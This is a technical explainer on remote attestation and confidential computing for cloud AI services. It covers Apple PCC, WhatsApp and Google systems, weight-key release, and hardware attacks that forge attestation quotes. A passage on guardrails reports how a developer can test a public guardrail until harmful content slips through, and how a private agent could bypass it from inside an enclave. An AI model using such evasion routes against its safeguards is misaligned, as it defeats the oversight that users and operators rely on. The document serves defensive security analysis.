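The device first checks the certificate chain. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, the family key signs the certificate for the individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. Without this check, the device would accept a report forged on any computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* recommends storing a copy of the root key in the verifier. If the device downloads the root key each time, an attacker on the network can substitute a fake root key and a fake chain signed with it.

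Next, the device checks AMD's list of revoked certificates and rejects firmware older than a minimum version. Without that minimum, the operator could run a genuine chip on old firmware and read the letter through a published security hole. According to CyberInsider, WhatsApp's system had this weakness at first because it trusted the version numbers that machines reported about themselves. A strict minimum can also temporarily reject a legitimate machine, because after an update the machine may keep signing with the key for its old version until AMD makes the new certificate available.

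The nonce in the evidence must match the one the device has just sent. Without this check, an attacker can record a valid report and replay it later. Suppose an attacker breaks into an enclave once and copies its channel key. After the provider fixes the vulnerability, the attacker still has the old key and a validly signed report to go with it. The WhatsApp audit rated the lack of freshness guarantees a high-severity finding. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, an attacker could have kept using software with known vulnerabilities indefinitely.

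A signed timestamp could also show freshness, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many enclaves have no trustworthy clock. Alternatively, a central service can send out a new identifier at regular intervals for many users to share. The enclave then needn't produce a new report for every user, but the evidence can be as old as the interval. Even a fresh nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The launch measurement in the signed report may be weeks old, and it won't show whether someone has since broken into the running program.

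The device then compares the measurement with its reference values. Without this check, a genuine, up-to-date chip would pass even if it were running a program that copies every letter. To work out the right value in advance, someone must be able to build the same software byte for byte, and a single embedded timestamp can change the result. AMD offers a looser method in which the software's owner signs the expected measurement and the verifier checks only who signed it. This is easier when the software changes every week, but the user has to trust the signer not to approve a bad version. Neither method establishes whether the measured software behaves well.

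Debug mode must be off. AMD reports this setting separately from the measurement, so the measurement can match the right software even when debugging is allowed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can then monitor the enclave from outside.

### Checking the GPU and tying it to the machine

A processor report doesn't cover the GPU, even if it passes every check. If nobody checks the GPU, the operator could attach one with confidential mode switched off and read the letter from its memory.

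On the H100, a verifier inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, it first collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case the driver has been tampered with, and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration. It looks up NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

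In the sequence that Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced on the H100, the session keys exist before the verifier has checked anything, and the user decides whether to move the GPU to the ready state. This doesn't support Asad and Grunseid's claim that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, which would make the check hard to skip. It is safer to assume that software has to enforce the check, and to look for that software in the measurement.

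Checks sometimes fail even though nothing has been tampered with. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known problem in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch in one record, at index 9, and suggests fully stopping the machine as part of the workaround. A service that routinely ignored this error would no longer be checking that part of the GPU.

A valid GPU report also doesn't show which machine the GPU is in. According to the 2025 Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine, and researchers exploited this by using a valid report from a different GPU.

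*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one way to join the two pieces of evidence. Software in the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and commits to it in the user data of the Intel quote, so the processor's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, also anchors trust in the processor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

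This shows that the software in the virtual machine presented that particular GPU report. The software still has to confirm that the report came from the GPU it is using, which is another reason to check the software's measurement. Nesting the reports would not have stopped the researchers in the Ars Technica article, because they had also extracted a processor's signing key and could forge the outer quote.

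### Matching the channel key

The last check confirms that the machine described in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that without this check, a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own.

The attack is simple if the report contains a nonce but no channel key. The doctor's device connects to the attacker's machine and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave and passes the fresh, genuine report back to the device. All the earlier checks succeed, so the device sends the letter. The attacker reads it, forwards it to the enclave and returns the real summary, so the doctor has no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential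 Virtual Machines*.

Including a channel key in the report stops this version of the attack, but the choice of key matters. A TLS server has a long-lived key that proves its identity and a temporary key for each connection that helps to produce the encryption keys. Many designs put only the long-lived key in the report. An attacker who steals it can open a new connection, sign their own temporary key with the stolen key and relay a genuine report that still matches. Gu, Chen and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, attests the server's temporary key for the current connection and holds back the device's outgoing data until the check succeeds.

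Opinions differ on how serious this is. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used a formal analysis tool to examine seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during TLS setup, and found all seven insecure. The flaw has a public vulnerability number, CVE-2026-33697, and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. They recommend attesting after the connection is complete, which Privasys, an affected company, began doing in September 2026. In their analysis, Meta's AI service was still vulnerable that month.

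Their attack works only if the private key that the report covers leaks from the enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its own assumptions, this would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker could also guess a key generated from bad random numbers, and cite a fault that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular attested-TLS system was compromised. Anjuna, a vendor in the field, accepts the finding in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but attributes the flaw to the protocol, not to the hardware or to attestation itself. That seems right, and it means a provider can fix the problem without new chips. Anyone choosing a service should ask which key the report covers and when the device checks it.

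A connection can also go to the wrong enclave. Two machines running the same software have the same measurement, so an attacker can divert the doctor's device from one to the other, and both the report and the channel key will still be genuine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces this problem to designs that send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. With these designs, the device can check what software is running but not whose machine it is running on.

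Diverting a request to another machine is dangerous if an attacker can take that machine apart. The WhatsApp auditors found that the service did not tie attestation to processors under Meta's control, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD processor from anywhere, heise online reported. A device can guard against this by also checking the ordinary certificate, or by comparing the chip identifier with a list of the provider's machines. However, AMD offers cloud providers a signing key whose certificates omit the chip identifier, because some providers don't want customers to recognise individual machines. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose linking the enclave's evidence to a TPM in the same physical machine to show that the machine is in a trusted data centre.

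### A worked check that fails

The hashes below are invented and have four characters each. A real SHA-384 hash, the kind AMD uses, has 96. The enclave loads three components:

| Component | Its hash | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0000 |
| Firmware | a3f0 | H(0000 \|\| a3f0) = 5be2 |
| Kernel and start-up files | 19d7 | H(5be2 \|\| 19d7) = c804 |
| Serving software | 6e5a | H(c804 \|\| 6e5a) = 2f9b |

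The measurement is 2f9b. A version of the serving software that logged prompts would have a different hash, perhaps f713, and the register would end at another value, such as e07d.

The doctor's device sends the nonce 7c41. The enclave's software writes a manifest containing that nonce, the hash of its channel key (d16c) and the hash of its GPU's report (3e88). The software then puts the manifest's hash (84ea) in the user data of the processor's report, and the processor signs that report.

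On this occasion, though, the operator has put a logging machine in front of the enclave. The logging machine has a valid certificate for the service's web address, so the browser padlock looks normal. It forwards the nonce and returns the enclave's evidence unaltered. The device confirms that the manifest hashes to 84ea, then works through the list:

| Check | In the evidence | What the device requires | Result |
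|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Leads to root key 51ce | 51ce, stored on the device | Pass |
| Revocation and firmware | Not revoked, version 24 | Not revoked, version 22 or later | Pass |
| Nonce | 7c41 | 7c41 | Pass |
| Measurement | 2f9b | 2f9b | Pass |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Pass |
| GPU report | Valid, hash 3e88 | Valid, and the same hash in the manifest | Pass |
| Channel key | d16c | 0b35, the key on this connection | **Fail** |

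The device closes the connection without sending the letter. The logging machine can't get around this by writing 0b35 into the manifest, because the manifest would no longer hash to 84ea, and the machine can't make the processor sign a new value.

Short descriptions of attestation often leave this step out. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things for the relying party to check: the signature chain, the measurement and the nonce. The evidence in this example passes all three checks.

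### Who runs the verifier

Few doctors will install a verifier, so the device may use a service to check the attestation. Google runs one for some of the confidential virtual machines in its own cloud. The service examines a machine's quote and returns a token, which the customer compares with a policy. Intel's Trust Authority service can check the evidence from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together.

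If the operator runs the verifier, the doctor has no independent evidence that the request is protected from the operator. The operator could issue a positive result for a machine with no enclave, and the doctor's device would still see a valid signature. The service is still useful against outside attackers, or against a single dishonest administrator who can't reach the verification system.

A chip maker's service is better in this respect, since the doctor has to trust the chip maker anyway. But the chip maker can't know which serving software a hospital would accept, so someone else has to supply that reference value. If the operator supplies it, the operator can choose one that matches a program with logging.

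Checking is strongest when the device receives the raw evidence and verifies it locally, using root keys and reference values it already stores. Even then, an operator that also writes the checking software could remove a check in the next update. For remote verifiers, Birkholz and colleagues suggest making the verifier attest itself before anyone accepts its results. The relying party then has to verify the verifier's own attestation some other way.

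### Releasing the key to a model's weights

The model owner has a similar problem to the doctor's. The weights have to be readable inside the enclave but nowhere else on the operator's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a method in their 2025 paper, which is a reference design and does not describe a deployed service. The operator stores only encrypted weights, and a *key management service* (KMS) holds the key that decrypts them. The release has four steps:

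1. The KMS holds the decryption key outside the enclave.
2. The enclave starts and opens a secure connection to the KMS, with programs on the host carrying the traffic.
3. The enclave sends a signed attestation document that contains a temporary public key.
4. The KMS verifies the document, encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, and sends it back.

Here the KMS is the relying party. Relaying messages helps an attacker much less than it did with the letter, because the KMS encrypts its reply with the key in the attestation, and only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave's program contains no secrets, so the parties can inspect it freely.

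Checking a model that runs on a GPU also requires combined evidence covering the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft specification for Microsoft's Azure cloud, covers cases where all three must be cryptographically bound and verified together before any key is released.

The location of the KMS determines who can override these checks. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own KMS, which may already have built-in rules for enclaves. However, the provider and anyone who takes over the model owner's cloud account can technically reach the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker with a stolen administrator login could find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without breaking the enclave.

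A model owner can avoid this by running a KMS on its own machines, but then it has to protect the keys itself and write software that checks attestations correctly, which is easy to get wrong. It can also put the KMS inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. The paper says that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a KMS inside one has to keep its keys in memory and stay running all the time.

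The release policy also needs regular maintenance. If the KMS accepts an enclave in debug mode, an attacker can probably extract the weights. If it still accepts an old version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation, and use the flaw to run code with access to the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise removing an enclave's access as soon as it is retired and logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

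## Finding out what the measured software does

In the worked check, the doctor's device would have rejected the prompt-logging version only because the device required the measurement 2f9b. If the provider had given the device the logging version's measurement, e07d, as the correct value, an enclave running that version would have passed every check. Attestation only identifies the software, so someone still has to inspect the code to find out what it does and show that the measurement belongs to that code.

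### From a hash to code that someone has read

The simplest step is for the provider to publish the binary, the program file that runs. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the measurement. But a binary consists of machine instructions, and even experts need a long time to work out what a large one does. They need longer if the provider has removed the *symbols*, the names that programmers gave to functions and variables.

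Source code is much easier to read than a binary, but a provider could publish clean source and run a binary built from something else. A *reproducible build* lets an outsider rule this out. Compiling the published source with the same tools and settings produces the same file, byte for byte, so the hashes match. Reproducible builds are hard to achieve for a whole virtual machine. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards one for WhatsApp's AI feature but had not fully succeeded.

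Users also need to know that they are all getting the same software. A provider could show researchers a clean version and run a different one for one doctor. A *transparency log* is a public, append-only record of approved releases, and the device refuses any enclave whose measurement isn't in it. The provider can still release a version that logs prompts, but the device will accept it only if its measurement is in the public log.

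Many logs use a *Merkle tree* to make later changes detectable. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Altering an old entry would change the root. To prove that a release is in the log, the keeper supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or three hashes for eight entries and 20 for a million. The device combines them with the release's own hash and checks that the result equals the signed root. A dishonest keeper could still maintain two trees and show them to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

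WhatsApp's log is simpler. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log and signs each entry, without using a Merkle tree. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare's honesty, although it is at least separate from Meta.

A log entry is only a hash, and the provider may publish the code later. Apple promises to publish each release of its AI cloud's software within 90 days of logging it, so a device can send a request to software that no outsider has seen. Meta gives binaries to researchers it considers eligible, but it may withhold a binary, typically for up to 90 days, if the binary contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced. Meta replaces its base image weekly and lets old ones expire within weeks, so researchers may receive an image after Meta has stopped using it. Late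 inspection may deter a dishonest provider, but it can't protect requests that users have already sent.

### What loads after the measurement

Even a careful reading of the measured code can miss something the program loads later. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclaves read configuration files after the hardware took the measurement. One setting makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added code that copied every message to an outside server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now blocks that setting and restricts which characters the other settings can contain. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure everything an enclave loads or treat it as hostile.

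Meta's current design follows much of this advice by using layered attestation. A program inside the measured image hashes the package containing the serving software, checks the hash against the log and adds the proof to the evidence it sends to the user's phone. It does the same for models and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text.

However, Meta keeps the models and system prompts private, so a phone can confirm that Meta logged a particular model, but the public can't examine that model. This affects integrity more than confidentiality. A worse model might leave out the penicillin allergy, but a model that only writes a summary for the doctor has no obvious way to send the letter elsewhere, because weights are numbers and Meta loads them in a format designed to avoid running hidden code.

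The parts of the software that are kept private matter more when the model can use tools. Meta has added web search to its system, and a search query has to leave the enclave. Meta applies safeguards to these queries, but in any such system, a model reading a letter about a rare disease could put the disease, or even the patient's name, into a query. It might do so by mistake or because a system prompt encouraged it. To judge the risk, an outsider needs to know which services the enclave can contact and what code limits the messages it sends.

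User data can also leave the enclave through ordinary logs, some of which operators need to keep a service running. Meta's software blocks text logs unless they match an approved pattern. The patterns are part of the measured image, so a researcher who has the image can check whether any of them would let a prompt through. Logs can leave unfiltered during startup, but only before the enclave creates the key for its encrypted channel, when no user has sent it anything yet.

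Auditors can see material that the public can't. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed WhatsApp's system prompt templates, logging and transparency proofs. Trail of Bits, the other auditor, reports that Meta fully fixed 16 of the firm's 28 findings before launch and partly fixed four. Meta left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why. Both audits date from August 2025, and Meta has revised its white paper twice since then. A log can show that a new version exists, but someone has to pay for another audit to review it.

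### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) with outside inspection in mind. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Apple sets five requirements for it:

1. *Stateless computation:* PCC uses the letter only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs.
2. *Enforceable guarantees:* Technical limits protect the letter, and they don't depend on outside components such as load balancers.
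3. *No privileged runtime access:* Apple's staff can't bypass the protections, even during an outage.
4. *Non-targetability:* An attacker can't go after one chosen doctor without attacking the whole system.
5. *Verifiable transparency:* Researchers can check these promises and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

All the servers, which Apple calls nodes, originally used Apple's own chips. They run a cut-down operating system with no remote shell and no general-purpose logging. A node runs only code that Apple has signed, and it is designed to prevent anyone from adding code while it is running. At every restart, the node replaces the random key that encrypts its working disk, which makes any leftover data unreadable. The user's device encrypts each request for a small group of nodes whose measurements match the log. Load balancers pass the request along but have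 no key to decrypt it.

Non-targetability addresses a risk that inspecting software can't remove. An attacker who takes apart one node and learns to read its memory could try to steer a particular doctor's requests to that node. PCC makes this difficult by hiding who is asking. A relay run by another company sees the device's network address but can't read the request, which it forwards to Apple without the address. The request also carries a credential that proves the device may use PCC without identifying it. Apple's load balancer therefore has to choose nodes without knowing whose request it is. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that this works only if Apple and the relay's operator don't share address information.

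Apple publishes the binaries of every production release and the source code of some important parts. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run a release and modify it to see how it behaves. Researchers test the release with demonstration models. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack on request data, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

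Drinor Selmanaj, a researcher at the security company Sentry, used this environment to find a flaw in the program that sets up a node at startup. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Selmanaj wrote files with full administrator rights and redirected some of the node's logs to another server. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), the logs revealed token counts, timing and request identifiers, but showed no sign of prompt text. The attack required a privileged position on the network, and Selmanaj demonstrated it only on research nodes. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, listed a fix by May 2026.

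The flawed program was genuine Apple software, so checking its measurement would not have revealed the problem. An outsider found the flaw because Apple had made the software available. The Space Lab reports that altered and clean nodes looked the same in the attestation fields that Selmanaj could inspect. This suggests that the measurement did not cover some of the settings a node reads, as was also the case at WhatsApp. Apple's security guide also has an appendix on services that accept new configuration while a node is running, according to a copy of its contents list on ConductAtlas.

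Inspecting the software can't show whether Apple sets up its nodes honestly. Apple issues the certificates that identify genuine nodes, and nobody can tell from an attestation whether Apple has issued a certificate to a machine that shouldn't have one. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2025), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over this process. Apple publishes a new report each quarter, covering the previous 12 months. The auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services, so the reports are not evidence of what the serving software does with a letter.

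### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some PCC requests on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements and promises to publish all the binaries, though Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple devices still accept only server software that Apple has approved. But Apple doesn't make the chips in the Google Cloud servers or run the buildings that house them, so it needed new evidence about the hardware.

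As part of that evidence, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. Apple does not say in the announcement who else can read the ledger. Trail of Bits reports that Meta's system once accepted processors from outside Meta's control, and that Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log.

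Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who wants to vouch for a fake machine therefore needs a signing key from each vendor. Apple doesn't specify the pairs, but the system includes Google's Titan security chip, which *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes as a hardware root of trust for Google's machines. Where Titan is one of the two roots, Google supplies part of the evidence about its own machines, so a doctor worried about Google would have to rely on the other vendor's part.

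Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and leaves it outside the trusted computing base. Apple puts it inside, because it doesn't want to rely on the enclave alone to stop an attacker who has privileged access to the host and might use side channels. Outsiders therefore need to inspect the host's software too, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that Apple and Google built an open-source version of it for this purpose. This gives outsiders much more code to read.

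*Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026) describes a scale for comparing cloud AI services, which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented at a conference. Level 0 relies largely on company policy. Level 1 adds a measured start-up and tamper-resistant logging, Level 2 adds verifiable transparency and non-targetability, and Level 3 adds defences against sophisticated side channels and tampered hardware. Apple has an interest in a scale that rewards its own features, but the levels are still useful for deciding what to ask a provider. An enclave service that publishes nothing about its software would not reach Level 2, however good its attestation.

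### Comparing Apple's software with its documentation

Dittmar and colleagues examined the PCC software on the user's device, which has to check the attestation and encrypt the request. They traced the messages between its programs on a Mac running macOS 15.5, then confirmed the results on a research iPhone running iOS 26.2. The device used the PCC protocol when they summarised a text in the Notes app. They had to reverse-engineer the programs because Apple publishes only part of the source code, offers no reproducible builds and strips the symbols from its binaries.

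The differences concern the tokens that authorise a request. A device identifies itself to Apple and receives a *token-granting token* (TGT). Through the relay, it exchanges the TGT for a batch of *one-time tokens* (OTTs). Each request carries an OTT outside the encryption, where Apple's gateway can check it, and the TGT inside, where only the node can read it. Apple signs both with *blind signatures*. The device disguises a token before Apple signs it and removes the disguise afterwards. Apple can later confirm that it signed the token, but cannot tell which device it signed it for.

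In the standard on which Apple based this scheme, each token contains a random nonce. Apple's devices instead calculate an OTT's nonce from the TGT and an extra value, the salt:

OTT nonce = SHA-256(TGT || salt)

Anyone with the TGT, the salt and the OTT can confirm that they belong together and so work out which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request. An attacker inside that node could already read the letter and see the TGT with each request, so the salt adds little to what the attacker can learn. The TGT does not reveal the doctor's identity.

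Dittmar and colleagues then changed the stored tokens to see what Apple's servers would accept:

| Test | Result | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Combine tokens from two Macs | Accepted, although Apple's documentation described a check that the OTT came from the TGT | None apparent |
| Use an OTT again | Accepted for between two and five uses | Small: the gateway could link those requests, but the testers had to restore the used token from a backup |
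| Blank out the TGT's signature | Accepted, although Apple's published source code includes a signature check | None apparent; it could weaken future measures against abuse |
| Request new TGTs repeatedly | One device obtained six before reaching a limit | None apparent |

These weaknesses could help someone get around Apple's usage limits, but they do not expose the text of a letter or the name of its sender. Apple clarified its documentation in response but did not change the protocol or the checks.

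The missing signature check matters mainly as a warning about verification. Someone who had only read the published source would have wrongly concluded that the node checked the signature. Apple may have turned the check off in a setting. But without a reproducible build, outsiders can't easily rule out other differences between the source and the running software, including some that might affect prompts.

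Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is weak evidence that PCC stores nothing, because a server could keep every request and never use it in an answer. They ran these tests between December 2025 and early March 2026, before the extension to Google Cloud, so the results apply to the original system.

### Google's analytics system

Google provides reproducible builds, which PCC lacks, for one of its systems. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes how the company gathers statistics on the use of AI features without seeing individual users' data. A phone encrypts data, such as a transcript from Google's Recorder app, and attaches an *access policy* listing the programs that may process it. A key management service in an enclave releases the decryption key only to enclaves running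 those programs. The phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software are in a public log. Anyone can rebuild the key service and the processing programs from open-source code and compare the hashes.

The policy also fixes the settings that matter for privacy, which avoids the kind of gap that Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp, but it doesn't fix the language model's prompt. The model, a small version of Google's open Gemma, sorts transcripts by topic, and Google supplies its weights and prompt while the enclave is running. A hostile prompt could instruct the model to pick out one person's transcript.

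Cheu and colleagues can allow this because the system releases only combined results with random noise added, under a rule called *differential privacy*. Let D and D′ be two collections of uploads that differ in a single upload, let M be the program that produces the results, and let S be any set of possible results. The program must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the results are about equally likely with or without any one transcript, whatever the model writes. Inspectors have to verify that the model processes each upload separately and that the noise is correct, but not the model itself. A service that summarises letters can't use this method, because each summary has to depend on one letter, and enough noise to hide the letter would make the summary useless.

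Google's system could still leak information through data lengths, timing and memory access patterns, as Cheu and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that the chip maker does not collude with Google. Outsiders can't verify that old data becomes unreadable on schedule, because the key service relies on a clock that the operator controls. Google has some reason to keep the clock accurate, since phones won't upload if the dates on the keys are wrong.

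| | Apple PCC | WhatsApp | Google's analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | Binaries and some source code | Binaries, for eligible researchers | Source code |
| Can they rebuild the software? | No | Not fully, when Trail of Bits audited it | Yes |
| Transparency log | Append-only, with detectable removals | Simple log kept by Cloudflare | Public log with proofs that an entry is in it |
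| The model | Researchers use demonstration models | Private, with its hash in the log | Open model, loaded at run time |

### Correct software can still make mistakes

Even software that outsiders can inspect completely may do its job badly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, studied this problem in guardrails, programs that check what an AI agent reads, writes or does and block anything harmful. An agent is a model that can use tools and take actions. In their system, the hardware measures an open-source guardrail in an enclave. The guardrail then loads the developer's private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. The user can get an attestation that includes a hash of the request and the answer. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to the attestation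 or the answer.

The guardrails were much less reliable. In one test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test a copy until they find something harmful that it lets through. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe.

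If a flaw in the measured software lets the private agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, with no executable code.

Their system doesn't try to hide requests from the agent's developer, and it sends them outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through one external service and Llama Guard through another. Users can see in the measured code which services it calls and decide whether to trust them, but the attestation doesn't cover what happens on those services. If a hospital used an agent built this way, the discharge letter would reach the model's provider in plaintext even if every check passed. Before buying such a service, the hospital should ask whether the model runs inside the enclave and which outside services the agent can contact.

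## How enclave protection has been broken

All the checks so far assume that the processor keeps its signing key secret and that the host can't learn anything useful by watching an enclave from outside. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers showed that both assumptions can fail. Some of their attacks require someone to open the server, but others need only control of the host's software, which a cloud administrator may have remotely.

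### Why encrypted memory can leak

A confidential virtual machine's memory chips hold only ciphertext, but current server processors encrypt it *deterministically*. The same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Suppose a program stores a series of yes-or-no answers at one address, and an attacker watching the wires sees the encrypted values 8f2a, 41c7, 8f2a and 8f2a. Even without the key, the attacker can tell that the first, third and fourth answers are the same and the second is different, so learning any one answer reveals the others.

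Mixing a counter that changes with every write into the encryption would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to store all the counters and protect them from tampering. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, calls deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers. That design could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel changed the encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB.

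The text of a discharge letter rarely repeats at the same address, so this weakness wouldn't reveal much of it directly. Cryptographic keys are more exposed. Signing software often works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table whose contents anyone can calculate. An attacker who recognises the ciphertext of the selected entry learns those bits. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

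s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *n* is a public constant, *d* is the private key and *k* is a secret number that the software uses for this signature only. Anyone with the message and its signature knows every value except *k* and *d*, so an attacker who learns *k* by watching the software produce a single signature can solve for the private key.

### Three attacks on the wires to memory

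In each of these attacks, the attacker places an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. WireTap and Battering RAM work on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What the attacker obtained | Which promise failed | The vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | An SGX attestation key | Secrecy of enclave memory, and with it attestation | Intel: out of scope, no vulnerability number |
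| Battering RAM | Physical access and a custom interposer | The ability to read and write SGX memory at will | Secrecy and integrity of enclave memory | Intel: the same, but a newer memory mode can help |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the host's operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and private keys from inside SGX and SEV-SNP enclaves | Secrecy of enclave memory, and with it attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no mitigations |

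These attacks showed that an attacker can tap a memory bus without a well-funded laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but Keysight (2025), a maker of test instruments, puts the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at between $50 and $1,000. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves.

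WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observes memory traffic. Its researchers used the stolen key to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and the network sent them the secret it shares among trusted machines. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the memory by making two addresses point to the same location, so an attacker can reach the enclave's data through an address outside the enclave. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that the two attacks exploit complementary sides of deterministic encryption, with WireTap mainly breaking confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity.

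Intel says a memory mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors can give extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM by adding a cryptographic integrity check to stored data. The check wouldn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail from reading data, because reading doesn't change anything the check could detect.

### A forged report that passes every check

The first two attacks did not reach TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says they were specific to third-generation Xeon processors and that the new work extends WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues tested a fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5.

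On an Intel server, a small Intel-signed enclave holds a Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing key and sign any quote on any computer. According to the Ritual post, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

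In the worked example of the discharge letter, a logging machine failed one check because it couldn't make the processor sign a new value. If the service ran on Intel processors and the attacker had a stolen certification key, the same machine would pass:

| Check | What the forger supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The real certificate that Intel issued for the stolen key | Pass |
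| Revocation and firmware | An up-to-date version, on a chip that nobody has reported | Pass |
| Nonce | 7c41, copied from the device's message | Pass |
| Measurement | 2f9b, copied from the genuine software | Pass |
| Debug mode | "Off" | Pass |
| GPU report | A genuine report from a GPU in another computer, with its hash in the forged quote | Pass |
| Channel key | 0b35, the logging machine's own key | Pass |

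The borrowed GPU report passes even though nobody has broken NVIDIA's signing keys. The report doesn't show which machine the GPU is in. The user relies on the processor's quote for that, and in this attack the quote is forged. Chuang and colleagues used this method against two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any enclave.

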